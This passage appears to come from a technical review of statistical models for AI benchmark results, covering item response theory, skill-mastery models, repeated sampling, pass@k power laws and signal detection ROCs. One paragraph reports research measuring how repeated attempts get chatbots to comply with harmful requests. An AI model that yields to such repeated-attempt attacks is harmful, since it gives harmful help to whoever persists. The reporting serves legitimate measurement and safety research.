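Here *Q* with a subscript of 0.50 is the point where the fitted sequence has completed half of its rise, and the other two are the points for a quarter and three quarters. If the six success rates are 0%, 0%, 10%, 90%, 100% and 100%, the boundary's position is 0.5 and its width is 0.125. If they are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the position is the same but the width is 0.5.

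An item can have a narrow boundary even if success on it rises gradually with ability. With six models, the width can't go below 0.1, and an item reaches that minimum whenever its whole rise falls between two neighbouring models, even if a model of intermediate strength would have passed half the time. The models are also unevenly spaced in ability. On MMLU, the weakest Qwen3 model scores 20 points below the next, and the second strongest scores 3 points below the strongest, but both gaps count as 0.2. The width is also relative to each item's own rise, so an item that climbs from 40% to 60% between two neighbours is as narrow as one that climbs from 0% to 100%. Hu and colleagues calculate a separate weight, which is lower for items with small rises.

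The measures are more useful for comparing benchmarks on the same set of models. GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, had the widest boundaries on average in all three sets of models. For the Qwen3 models, the fitted sequence was completely flat on 62% of items in PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, so most of its items had no boundary to measure.

### Items that stronger models fail more often

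The fitted sequence never falls, but the observed success rates sometimes do. Hu and colleagues tested each item at the 5% level and flagged it if its falls were too large to be chance. The table gives the percentage of items they flagged.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56 | 48 | 58 |
| MMLU | 32 | 27 | 31 |
| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 25 | 26 | 37 |
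| PopQA (short factual answers) | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 9 | 4 | 28 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 8 | 4 | 7 |

Even if success never fell with ability on any item, the test would flag as many as about 5% of items by chance. The MATH figures are close to that, but the GPQA figures are far above it. In all three logistic models, success never falls as ability rises, so about half of the GPQA items don't fit any of them with the AI models in this order.

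Guessing may explain part of the problem. A weak model that picks at random passes a four-option question 25% of the time, while a somewhat stronger model that always picks a tempting wrong option never passes. The lower asymptote can't represent this drop, because it only sets a minimum pass rate. But guessing can't explain all of the problem, since PopQA and TriviaQA have no options and still had rates of 20% or more.

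Faulty items are another cause. Hu and colleagues present one flagged item from each benchmark, and all six had something wrong with the question, the answer key or the grading. In the GSM8K example, a man staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8 in the morning until 11 at night. The key gives 360, as if he had stopped at 11 in the morning. The three largest Qwen3 models answered 1,800, which is correct, in all 60 attempts, and the grader failed them every time. (These six were illustrations, so they don't show how many of the flagged items are faulty.)

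The MMLU example is a more serious problem for anyone inferring capabilities from a table of results. Two of its four options name the same logical fallacy, one in English and one in Latin, and the answer key accepts only the English name. All 120 responses gave one of these two. The six models, from smallest to largest, passed 20, 0, 20, 19, 0 and 1 times out of 20. They differed only in which of the two equally good answers they usually chose, but these counts could be mistaken for evidence of a capability that some models have and others lack.

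The result for GSM8K with mixed families probably arises instead because models from different families fail different problems, so no single order of strength fits them all. Close scores are a less likely explanation. The four strongest models in that set scored within 2.5 points of each other, which makes their order unreliable, but the four strongest Qwen3 models were just as close, and only 9% of items were flagged there.

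Reliable flags also require many attempts. When Hu and colleagues used 5 responses per model instead of 20, only 65% of GPQA items kept the same verdict, compared with 94% of MATH items.

### One rising ability and a remainder

Estimating difficulty from the models' own results is partly circular. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used difficulty labels based on people, starting with METR's time-horizon data, which records how long each task takes a skilled person. On tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, success rose by 6 percentage points a year before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and by 37 points a year afterwards. On tasks of under a minute, it stopped rising. This looks as though models had acquired a new capability for longer tasks.

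A Rasch model with a single, steadily rising ability reproduced most of this pattern. For the later period, it gave gains of 39 points a year on the 15-to-60-minute tasks and 2 points a year on the shortest ones. As ability rises, success on easy tasks gets close to 100% and can't improve much further, while harder tasks reach the steep part of the curve relating ability to success. The model fit less well for tasks longer than four hours, where it gave a gain of 13 points a year and the actual gain was 21.

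Meng and colleagues looked for this remainder in LiveCodeBench, which has results for 66 models on 1,055 competitive programming problems labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, then compared older and newer models of equal ability on the hard ones. The newer models did better by 0.40 units on the ability scale, enough to raise a solve rate from 18% to 25%. The result held when they resampled problems, contests or individual models, but not when they resampled whole model families, of which there were only 11.

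The figure of 0.40 for this advantage assumes that hard problems have the same slope as the others. If their slope is 0.83, the advantage grows to 0.74, and at about 1.22 it disappears. The data could not determine both the slope and the advantage, because a steeper slope would also make the most capable models do especially well on hard problems.

### Keeping the success rate

The slope is easy to get wrong. Meng and colleagues simulated results with a true slope of 1.0. When they fitted the curve to the number of successes in each cell, the estimate was 0.83. When they first scored each cell as a pass if at least half of the attempts succeeded and a fail otherwise, the estimate dropped to 0.49. On hard items, this rounding turns nearly every cell into a fail whatever the model's ability, so the curve looks flat. An evaluator who used the rounded table would have concluded that success on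 hard problems rose much more gradually with ability than it did.

Rounding ten attempts to one result could also have the opposite effect, making a gentle curve look steep on items of middling difficulty. A model with a 70% chance of success per attempt succeeds in at least five of ten attempts 95% of the time, while a model with a 30% chance does so only 15% of the time.

Fractional-response item response theory avoids the rounding. If a model succeeds in *k* of *n* attempts at an item, the cell contributes

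$$k\log P+(n-k)\log(1-P)$$

to the quantity that the fit maximises, where *P* comes from the item response curve. Ten successes in ten attempts then count for more than one success in one. That mattered for LiveCodeBench, where most older models had ten attempts per problem and most newer ones had one. When Meng and colleagues gave every cell equal weight, the advantage of the newer models vanished. They then planted a known advantage of 0.45 in simulated data with the same numbers of attempts. The weighted fit recovered 0.50, and the unweighted one gave −0.09.

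The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the probability given by the curve. This assumption fit the real data badly. Older models succeeded on 3.8% of attempts at hard problems but solved only 7.0% of those problems at least once in ten attempts, compared with 19.6% in a simulation with independent attempts. The successes were concentrated on a few problems, which a smooth curve across models doesn't show.

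### Skill-mastery models

Logistic curves put all models on one scale. Skill-mastery models, which psychologists call cognitive diagnosis models, give each model a list of skills that it has or lacks. The best known is DINA. Let α*ᵢₖ* be 1 if model *i* has skill *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *qⱼₖ* be 1 if item *j* requires that skill. Then

$$\eta_{ij}=\prod_{k}\alpha_{ik}^{\,q_{jk}},\qquad P(\text{pass})=(1-s_j)^{\eta_{ij}}\,g_j^{\,1-\eta_{ij}}$$

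The product η*ᵢⱼ* is 1 only if the model has every skill the item requires. A model that has them all passes unless it slips, and a model missing any of them passes only at the guess rate. Take an item that needs algebra, geometry and counting, with a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 5%. A model with all three skills passes 90% of the time. A model with two of them passes 5% of the time, the same as a model with none. With a single skill, DINA reduces to the two-class model.

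Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, applied DINA to 2,765 language models and 903 problems from the hardest level of MATH. Because they had no list of the skills each problem needs, they converted the text of each problem and its solution into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, grouped similar problems into 28 clusters, and treated each cluster as a first guess at a skill. Fitting DINA to the passes and failures kept most of this grouping, but added skills to some problems and moved others to a different skill.

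Liu and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. With 30 skills, 1,000 items, 3,000 models, and slip and guess rates of 30%, it classified about 98% of individual skills correctly but got the complete list of skills right for only 61% of models. With rates of 20%, it got the complete list right for 98% of models. The simulated models had all-or-none skills, so the test shows that the method can find such skills when they exist, but not what results it would give if every skill were graded. The theorem they cite to support the method requires every possible combination of skills to occur among the tested models, and 28 skills allow 268 million combinations.

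In *SKILLEVAL*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a larger table, with 3,811 models and 9,523 items from five benchmarks. They asked a language model to list the skills each question needs and merged the answers into 100 skills. Human annotators accepted 84% of a sample of these assignments. Despite the name, "mastery" of each skill is graded from 0 to 1, so SkillEval is a latent trait model with 100 dimensions.

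The fitted profiles were stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between training runs. They also differed modestly between models. In 81 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, Arda and colleagues found clear differences on 14 of the 100 skills. The tuned version was ahead on 11 of these, most of which involved following instructions.

### Whether either study tested a continuous rival

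Arda and colleagues compared SkillEval with other continuous models, including the two-parameter logistic model, which gives each AI model a single ability. They measured how often a randomly chosen pass received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. On items used in fitting, the two-parameter model scored 86% and SkillEval 82%, so one number per AI model predicted better than SkillEval's hundred. But the comparison favoured the two-parameter model, which estimates each item's difficulty and slope directly, while SkillEval has to infer them from the item's text. On unseen items, where the two-parameter model can't make predictions, a neural network with unnamed dimensions scored 75% and SkillEval 72%.

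A single ability still doesn't capture all the differences between models. Arda and colleagues used SkillEval to send each unseen question to the AI model with the best predicted chance of passing it, and got 65.7% right, compared with 61.6% for the strongest single model. A router based on one ability would send every question to the same model, so the gain suggests that models have different strengths. They also report that on 723 of 1,905 test items, at least one model with 13 billion parameters or fewer passed while the strongest model failed. Those 723 are nearly all of the roughly 732 items the strongest model failed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because with this many small models, at least one is almost certain to guess correctly. If twenty models guessed independently on a four-option question, all of them would fail only 0.3% of the time.

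Every model in these comparisons is continuous, so none of them tests all-or-none skills against graded ones. Liu and colleagues used all-or-none skills, but their three listed contributions do not include a comparison with a continuous model. They emphasise the comparison between their first guess about which problems need which skills and the version revised using the response data.

A good fit by either family does not by itself show which structure is real. With 28 all-or-none skills, an AI model can have anywhere from 0 to 28, and that count can approximate a graded ability, much as extra classes can approximate a continuous trait. Conversely, a latent trait model with steep curves can closely match data from all-or-none skills. To compare the families fairly, an evaluator would fit both to the same responses, with the same list of required skills for each item, and see which better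 predicts held-out responses.

A more direct test of DINA uses its prediction that a model with two of the three skills an item needs will do no better on that item than a model with none. An evaluator could estimate each model's skills from half of the items and compare success rates on the other half. If success rates rose with the number of required skills even among models that lacked at least one, DINA's rule for combining skills would be wrong, although each skill might still be all-or-none.

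## Repeated attempts at the same item

With one attempt per item, nobody can tell whether a model would pass an item every time or just got lucky. The simplest way to find out is to run the same test on the same model again. If the capabilities of the model that passed 60 of 100 items are all-or-none, the two runs will agree on every item. If it has a 60% chance of passing each item, the runs will agree on about 52% of items, with 36% passed both times and 16% failed both times. Real models fall between these two cases, and the rate of agreement measures how close they are to each.

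### What a second attempt adds

Let *p* be the model's success probability on an item, and let μ be the average of *p* over all items, which is the expected score. The evaluator wants to know how much *p* varies from item to item:

$$\mathrm{Var}(p)=E[p^2]-\mu^2$$

If a model has probability *p* of passing an item, its chance of passing twice is *p*², so the share of items it passes in both runs estimates *E*[*p*²], the average of *p*² over items. If the model scores 60% and passes 50% of items twice, the variance of *p* across items is about 0.50 − 0.60² = 0.14. The largest variance possible with a mean score μ of 0.60 is μ(1 − μ) = 0.24, which requires every *p* to be 0 or 1.

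A single attempt at each item can't provide this estimate. The chance of passing a randomly chosen item is μ, however the success probabilities are spread, so the results contain information only about the average of *p*.

Dividing the variance by its maximum gives a number between 0 and 1:

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The correlation ρ between two attempts at the same randomly chosen item is 1 if every item is all-or-none and 0 if the model has the same chance of passing every item. For a model that scores 60%, two runs give the same result on a share 0.52 + 0.48ρ of the items.

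With more than two attempts, it is tempting to calculate each item's pass rate and take the variance of those rates. That overstates the spread, because the rates also vary by luck. If a model has a 60% chance on every item and gets five attempts at each, its pass rates will have a variance of 0.048 even though *p* doesn't vary at all. The correction for *R* attempts is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(p)=s^2(\hat p)-\frac{1}{R}\cdot\text{average of }\frac{R}{R-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

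where *p̂* is an item's pass rate and *s*² is the variance of those rates across items.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, applied this estimator to 16 models that attempted 99 recent programming problems five times each. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its attempts, almost the same rate as the model in the example. It passed 47.5% of the problems all five times, compared with the 7.5% expected if it had the same chance of passing each problem. Its ρ was 0.78, so two runs would agree on about 89% of the problems. Among the 14 models with consistent settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo, one of the weakest models.

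A few attempts per problem are enough to estimate ρ roughly. When Zhou and colleagues used two runs on half of the problems to predict ρ on the other half, the average error was about 0.1. Using all five runs lowered it only to 0.08.

### The Beta distribution and its shapes

The variance is a single number, and very different sets of success probabilities can share it. To describe the whole set, analysts usually assume a Beta distribution, whose density is

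$$f(p)\propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

The parameters α and β control the density's shape near 0 and 1. If both are below 1, the density peaks at both ends. If both are above 1, it has a single peak in between. If α is below 1 and β is above 1, most items have probabilities close to 0, and progressively fewer have higher ones. The average probability is α/(α + β), and ρ is 1/(α + β + 1).

All four distributions in this table have an average of 60%, so a single run could not tell them apart.

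| α and β | Shape | Two runs agree | Five attempts all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.10 | two sharp peaks | 90% | 80% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | two mild peaks | 76% | 51% |
| 3 and 2 | one broad hump | 60% | 21% |
| 30 and 20 | one narrow hump | 53% | 10% |

The programming results look like the first row. On average across the 16 models, 79.7% of problems had either five passes or five failures, and every fitted α and β was below 1.

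An all-or-none capability with occasional guesses and slips could also produce 80% agreement, if the guess rate and slip rate were both about 4.4%. But then nearly all the remaining problems would have one result that differed from the other four, and only about 2% of all problems would have two or three passes. The averages that Zhou and colleagues published imply about 9%, so these intermediate results are uncommon but do occur. The all-or-none account could still fit if slip rates varied from problem to problem, but a slip rate of 50% on some problems is hard to distinguish from a graded capability.

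Getting the same result on all five attempts doesn't prove that a model will always get that result. A model with a 90% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it all five times 59% of the time.

### Why two peaks over items do not make a skill all-or-none

The two peaks concern one model's success on a particular set of items, only one of the three levels of the question. A smoothly graded ability can produce two peaks if the items differ enough in difficulty.

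Suppose a model's success follows the Rasch curve, and the difficulties of the items are centred on its ability. If the difficulties follow a logistic distribution exactly as wide as the Rasch curve, every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally common. If they are less spread out, the distribution of success probabilities has one peak, and if they are more spread out, it has two. With difficulties five times as wide as the curve, the model has less than a 10% chance on 39% of the items, more than a 90% chance on another 39%, and something in between on only 22%. If its ability then rises by one unit, enough to take a 50% chance to 73%, the share of items it is nearly certain to pass grows from 39% to 44%, and the share it is nearly certain to fail shrinks to 35%. The distribution has two peaks throughout, even though the model improves gradually.

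The benchmark's designers therefore strongly influence the shape. Zhou and colleagues point out that a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would have shown more variation between attempts.

Temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its next word, also affects the results. Near zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so almost every success probability is 0 or 1, whether the capability is graded or all-or-none. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, and their two peaks would probably be less sharp at the 0.6 to 1.0 common in studies of repeated sampling.

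A single hump is no better as evidence of a graded skill. A model that lacks a skill entirely and guesses on true-or-false questions will have a hump at 50%. (Two peaks in the success of separately trained models on the same item would be a different kind of evidence, which a later section covers.)

### How many components the data support

A mixture of two Beta distributions might fit better than one if some items test a skill that a model has and others test one it lacks. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of one to four Beta distributions to 104 combinations of a model and a benchmark, with up to 80 attempts per item. A single component had the best BIC, a selection criterion with a relatively heavy penalty for complexity, in 95% of cases.

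That figure doesn't rule out two kinds of item, because a single Beta distribution can have two peaks. Most of the benchmarks were also mathematics competitions with only about 30 problems, too few to justify the three extra parameters of a second component. On a set of 3,600 graduate-level science questions, BIC selected one component in only 43% of fits. It always selected one with five attempts per question, but selected at least two in 75% of fits with 35 or more attempts.

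The number of attempts limits what the results can show, just as the number of items did in the comparison of classes and traits. With *m* attempts per item, the results depend only on the averages of *p*, *p*², …, *p*^*m*. A mixture of *H* components has 3*H* − 1 parameters, so five attempts can identify at most two components.

The simple model predicts well. Tironi and colleagues used it to estimate two summary measures of results over 60 attempts from five attempts per item. Their average error on the science questions was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for a method that treated each item's observed pass rate as its true success probability. On the two groups of mathematics benchmarks, the errors were 4.8 and 6.6 points, compared with 12.9 and 14.8 for the other method. Counting directly is more accurate when the evaluator already has as many attempts as the prediction covers.

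### Pass@k

Researchers often report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For one item, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, as in the opening section, because *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a benchmark, it is the average over items, which depends heavily on how *p* is spread. If a model's average *p* is 60%, its pass@4 is 97% when *p* is the same on every item, 69% when *p* follows the first Beta distribution in the table, and 60% when every item is all-or-none. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that for a given score, any spread in *p* lowers pass@*k* when *k* is at least 2. Such spread is one reason the older models in the study by Meng and colleagues solved so few hard programming problems even once in ten attempts.

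To estimate pass@*k* from *n* attempts with *c* successes, the usual method asks how often a random selection of *k* of those attempts would contain no success:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With one success in ten attempts, this gives a pass@5 of 50%. Using the observed 10% as *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* would give 41%, but that shortcut underestimates pass@*k* on average.

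### Why the total falls so slowly

When researchers let models try very many times, they found a regularity. The negative logarithm of the average pass@*k*, which is close to the failure rate once failures are rare, falls as a power of the number of attempts:

$$-\log(\text{average pass@}k)\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is odd, because the same measure on a single item should be about (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially as *k* grows. An item with *p* = 1% has a 37% chance of being unsolved after 100 attempts, but only a 0.004% chance after 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that individual items do behave this way in the same data that give a power law overall.

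The explanation lies in the items with very low success probabilities. After *k* attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the items with *p* well above 1/*k* and has mostly failed those well below it. The remaining failure rate is therefore roughly the share of items with *p* below 1/*k*. If the density of *p* near 0 is *C p*^(*b* − 1), that share shrinks in proportion to *k*^(−*b*). More exactly, because (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to *e*^(−*kp*) when *p* is small,

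$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp\;\approx\;C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant factor for any given *b*. For a Beta distribution, the exponent *b* is simply α. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the total implies a tail of this shape near 0.

They tested the explanation on existing records in which the Pythia models, a family of small and now very old language models, made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition mathematics problems. The last two columns here follow from their fitted values of *a* and *b*.

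| Model | Exponent *b* | Problems solved within 10,000 attempts | Increase in attempts needed to halve the failure measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.194 | 26% | 36-fold |
| Pythia 410M | 0.286 | 67% | 11-fold |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.336 | 83% | 8-fold |
| Pythia 12B | 0.370 | 87% | 6.5-fold |

Most of these models had no second peak near 100%. Their success probabilities were usually at most about 1% or 10%, with a long tail of lower values.

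Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in attempts to get chatbots to comply with 159 harmful requests, with exponents from 0.26 to 0.49. Llama 3 8B was the exception. Its resistance fell faster than any power law, because every request got through within the permitted number of attempts and there were no very resistant requests to slow the total down. (Those attempts came in batches and stopped at the first success, so the assumption of independence is shakier for them.)

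A graded ability could easily produce such a tail. If item difficulties follow a logistic distribution *s* times as wide as the Rasch curve, the exponent is 1/*s*, so producing Pythia 12B's exponent would require a distribution about 2.7 times as wide as the curve. An all-or-none skill could also produce the tail if guess rates vary from item to item. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the pattern partly reflects people's choices, since designers build benchmarks with a range of difficulty and researchers pay more attention to results that form neat power laws.

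The results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a failed item is usually one the model can never solve. In records that Bay and Yearick analysed, Llama 3 8B passed 27% of its attempts at competition mathematics problems but solved 98% of the problems at least once in 10,000 attempts. Some of those solutions may have been lucky, since a guess that is right one time in 1,000 is almost sure to succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts. To separate competence from luck, an evaluator should look at the size of *p* and not just at whether the model ever succeeded.

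### Correlated attempts and the limits of voting

Because attempts at the same item are correlated, extra attempts add less information about a model's general accuracy than their number suggests. Bay and Yearick express this as an effective number of attempts per item:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

However large *n* becomes, *n* attempts at an item are never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent ones. They estimated ρ at between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on two mathematics benchmarks, so 10,000 attempts at each problem were equivalent to about two independent ones. Zhou and colleagues derived the same limit differently and calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Adding items is a better way to make a score more precise, but repeated attempts are useful for learning how *p* is distributed.

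The correlation comes almost entirely from differences between items. To check whether attempts at the same problem are also correlated, Bay and Yearick compared five sessions in which a small Llama model tried each of 500 problems 256 times. They estimated the correlation within a problem at 0.0007. The model's chance of solving each problem barely changed from session to session, which supports treating attempts at the same problem as independent, at least for one wording and one temperature.

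Analysts who ignore variation between items can be badly overconfident. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared two latent class models of repeated verdicts by language models. One used a single error rate for all items in a class, and the other let the rate vary between items according to a Beta distribution. On one benchmark, the single-rate model's intervals were about twelve times narrower, and it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings.

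Correlation between judgments also limits the benefit of majority voting. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) found that the number of correct judgments per question clustered at the two extremes, where nearly all or nearly none of the panel was right, and that the majority's error rate stayed about level as the panel grew. If the judgments had been independent and usually right, the majority vote would have become more reliable in larger panels.

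As one model makes more attempts at a problem, majority voting settles on the answer it gives most often. On Bay and Yearick's 500 problems, the small Llama model was right in about 27% of attempts. It produced at least one correct answer to 88% of the problems, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. Only 20% of the problems had a success probability above one half. Voting also got many problems below that level right, because the wrong answers were scattered and the correct answer was still the most common.

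Voting can therefore make graded success look all-or-none. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. Its wrong answers to the first question vary widely, but half of all its responses to the second give the same wrong answer. With enough votes, it will almost always pass the first question and fail the second. An evaluator who recorded only the result of the vote would conclude that the model could answer only the first question.

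### Absent or merely rare

A mixture of passes and failures on one item rules out a success probability of exactly 0 or 1, but it doesn't determine the value very closely. For example, Mythos Preview rose from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 in 10, as covered in *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so the chance of success may not have changed.

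If every attempt fails, the rule of thumb from the opening section puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of attempts. That limit is the value of *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all 1,000 attempts at an item, the 95% upper limit on its chance of success per attempt is about 0.3%, or three divided by the number of attempts. A model with a 0.1% chance would fail all 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation with no recorded disasters was safe. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million attempts, all of them failures.

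No number of failures can bring the limit to zero, so concluding that a capability is absent also requires an assumption about how likely very small success probabilities were before testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends using whatever relevant information is available. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that *p* is exactly 0. If all other values of *p* are equally likely, 1,000 failures raise that chance to 99.9%. If the other values instead follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 1.8, which puts more weight near 0, the same failures raise it only to 79%.

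If the power-law tail of success probabilities has exponent *b* and continues down to 0, an item that a model has failed *n* times has a chance of about 1 − 2^(−*b*) of being solved in the next *n* attempts. With Pythia 12B's exponent, that chance is 23%, whether *n* is a thousand or a million. But nobody has observed the tail below a success probability of about one in 10,000 for these models, and if some items have a success probability of zero, the chance would eventually fall towards zero as *n* grows.

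## Yes-no answers and confidence ratings

Many items ask for a yes or a no, such as whether a piece of code has a bug or whether an agent should call a tool. When a language model keeps wrongly answering no, the cause may be a strict criterion for saying yes rather than a lack of information. To find out which, an evaluator also needs items for which the right answer is no. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests when a model should use a tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, when both kinds of item were weighted equally. But gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most items, including many where it shouldn't have.

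The hit rate *H* is how often the model answers yes when yes is right, and the false-alarm rate *F* is how often it answers yes when no is right. A more lenient criterion for answering yes raises both. The ROC curve plots *H* against *F* as the criterion varies, and the all-or-none and graded accounts predict different shapes for it.

### Three predictions for the ROC

The classic all-or-none theory is the high-threshold model. On an item with a signal, such as a real bug, the test-taker detects the signal with probability *p* and answers yes. Otherwise no information gets past the detection threshold, and the test-taker guesses. Items without a signal never cross the threshold, so every yes to them is a guess and *F* is simply the guessing rate. This gives a straight line:

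$$H=p+(1-p)F$$

In signal detection theory, every item produces some amount of evidence, and the test-taker answers yes when the evidence exceeds the criterion. In the simplest Gaussian version, the evidence has a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of item, but its average is higher by *d′* standard deviations when there is a signal. The ROC is then a curve:

$$H=\Phi\big(d'+z(F)\big)$$

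Here *z* is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve Φ. Rearranging gives the sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). The position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two distributions is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. A positive *c* means the test-taker is reluctant to answer yes.

Luce proposed a third theory in 1963, the low-threshold model. It also has only two internal states, but items without a signal can cross the threshold too, with probability *q*. A cautious test-taker always answers no below the threshold and answers yes to only some of the items above it. This test-taker's ROC is a steep line from the origin to the corner where *F* = *q* and *H* = *p*. A lenient test-taker answers yes to everything above the threshold and to some of the items below it, which gives a shallower line from that corner to the point where both rates are 100%.

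The table compares hit rates under the three theories, with parameters chosen so that the area under each ROC is 0.8. This requires *p* = 0.6 for the high-threshold model and *d′* = 1.19 for the Gaussian model. The low-threshold model uses *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.15.

| False-alarm rate | High threshold | Low threshold | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 5% | 13% |
| 5% | 62% | 25% | 32% |
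| 15% | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| 30% | 72% | 79% | 75% |
| 50% | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| 80% | 92% | 94% | 98% |

When the false-alarm rate is between 20% and 30%, the high-threshold and Gaussian predictions differ by at most about 4 points, so a test with an ordinary criterion can hardly distinguish them. They differ most when the criterion is very strict. A high-threshold test-taker could then find 60% of the bugs with almost no false alarms, while a Gaussian one would find very few.

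The low-threshold model is harder to reject because its ROC is two straight lines that meet at a corner, which looks much like a curve when there are only a few points. If the position of the corner varies across items or people, the average looks even smoother. Kellen, Erdfelder and colleagues (2016) revived the model and tested it on existing yes-no data and on data from ranking tasks. McAdoo, Key and Gronlund report in *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* that it fit the ranking data about as well as signal detection theory did. A curved ROC is therefore evidence against the high-threshold model, but not against all-or-none states in general.

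### How confidence ratings bend a straight line

Researchers can trace an ROC directly by moving the criterion, for example by changing the rewards for hits and false alarms or the share of items with a signal. Each setting gives only one point and takes many trials. Asking for a confidence rating with every answer takes far fewer trials. In a memory test, a participant might rate each word from 1 (surely new) to 6 (surely on the list). The researcher first counts only the 6s as yes, then the 5s and 6s, and so on, which gives five points from a single session.

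However, ratings add a step between the internal state and the response. A person whose memory is entirely all-or-none might recognise 45% of the old words as old and 45% of the new words as new, and guess on the rest with no information about them. This person might still vary the ratings for recognised words, giving old ones a 6 half the time, a 5 in 30% of cases and a 4 in 20%, and new ones a 1, 2 or 3 in the same proportions. The guesses might fall mostly in the middle of the scale, with 30% each at 3 and 4, 15% each at 2 and 5, and 5% each at 1 and 6.

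| Ratings counted as yes | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Gaussian prediction, *d′* = 1.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8% | 25.3% | 23.3% |
| 5–6 | 11.0% | 47.0% | 48.6% |
| 4–6 | 27.5% | 72.5% | 72.3% |
| 3–6 | 53.0% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| 2–6 | 74.8% | 97.3% | 96.8% |

All five points are within 2 percentage points of the Gaussian curve, even though memory in this example has no degrees. If the same person had only answered "old" or "new" while the researcher moved the criterion, only the guesses would have changed. The hit rate would have been 45 percentage points above the false-alarm rate at every setting, so the points would have formed a straight line.

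For this reason, ROCs from a moved criterion are better evidence, but they haven't settled the question for word recognition. As McAdoo and colleagues recount, Bröder and Schütz argued in 2009 that only such ROCs are a valid test, and in three experiments they found that a threshold model fit better. In 2012, Dube and colleagues found that signal detection theory fit both the answers and the response times better. In 2013, Kellen, Klauer and Bröder replied that threshold models fit individual participants better after a suitable penalty for complexity.

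### Confidence in missed words

Kellen and Klauer (2015), in *Signal Detection and Threshold Modeling of Confidence-Rating ROCs*, tested the all-or-none account without fitting curves. They used nine published experiments in which participants had learned some words weakly and others strongly, and looked only at the misses, the old words that participants had rated as new. On the all-or-none account, a participant who misses a word has failed to detect it and has no information about it. Extra study makes detection more likely, but it should not affect how confidently participants call an undetected word new.

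The graded account predicts a difference, because missed strong words will usually fall closer to the criterion than missed weak words. Suppose that, in standard deviations above the average for new words, the average evidence is 0.7 for weak words and 1.4 for strong words, the criterion is at 0.6, and the boundary between ratings 2 and 3 is at 0.1. Then 60% of the missed weak words would get one of the two most confident "new" ratings, compared with 46% of the missed strong words. The test requires the rating boundaries to be the same for both kinds of word, but it doesn't require the evidence to be normally distributed.

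Kellen and Klauer found that the ratings fit the all-or-none account. McAdoo and colleagues then showed that this result depends on which new words are on the test. Their participants studied 100 words, half of them once and half three times. In the first experiment, each new word on the test was a close associate of a studied word, such as "bow" for "arrow". In the second, the new words had little connection to the studied ones, such as "thief" for "arrow". In the first experiment, 67% of misses (studied words judged to be new) got one of the two most confident ratings when the word had been studied once, and 61% did when it had been studied three times. In the second, the shares were 68% and 67%.

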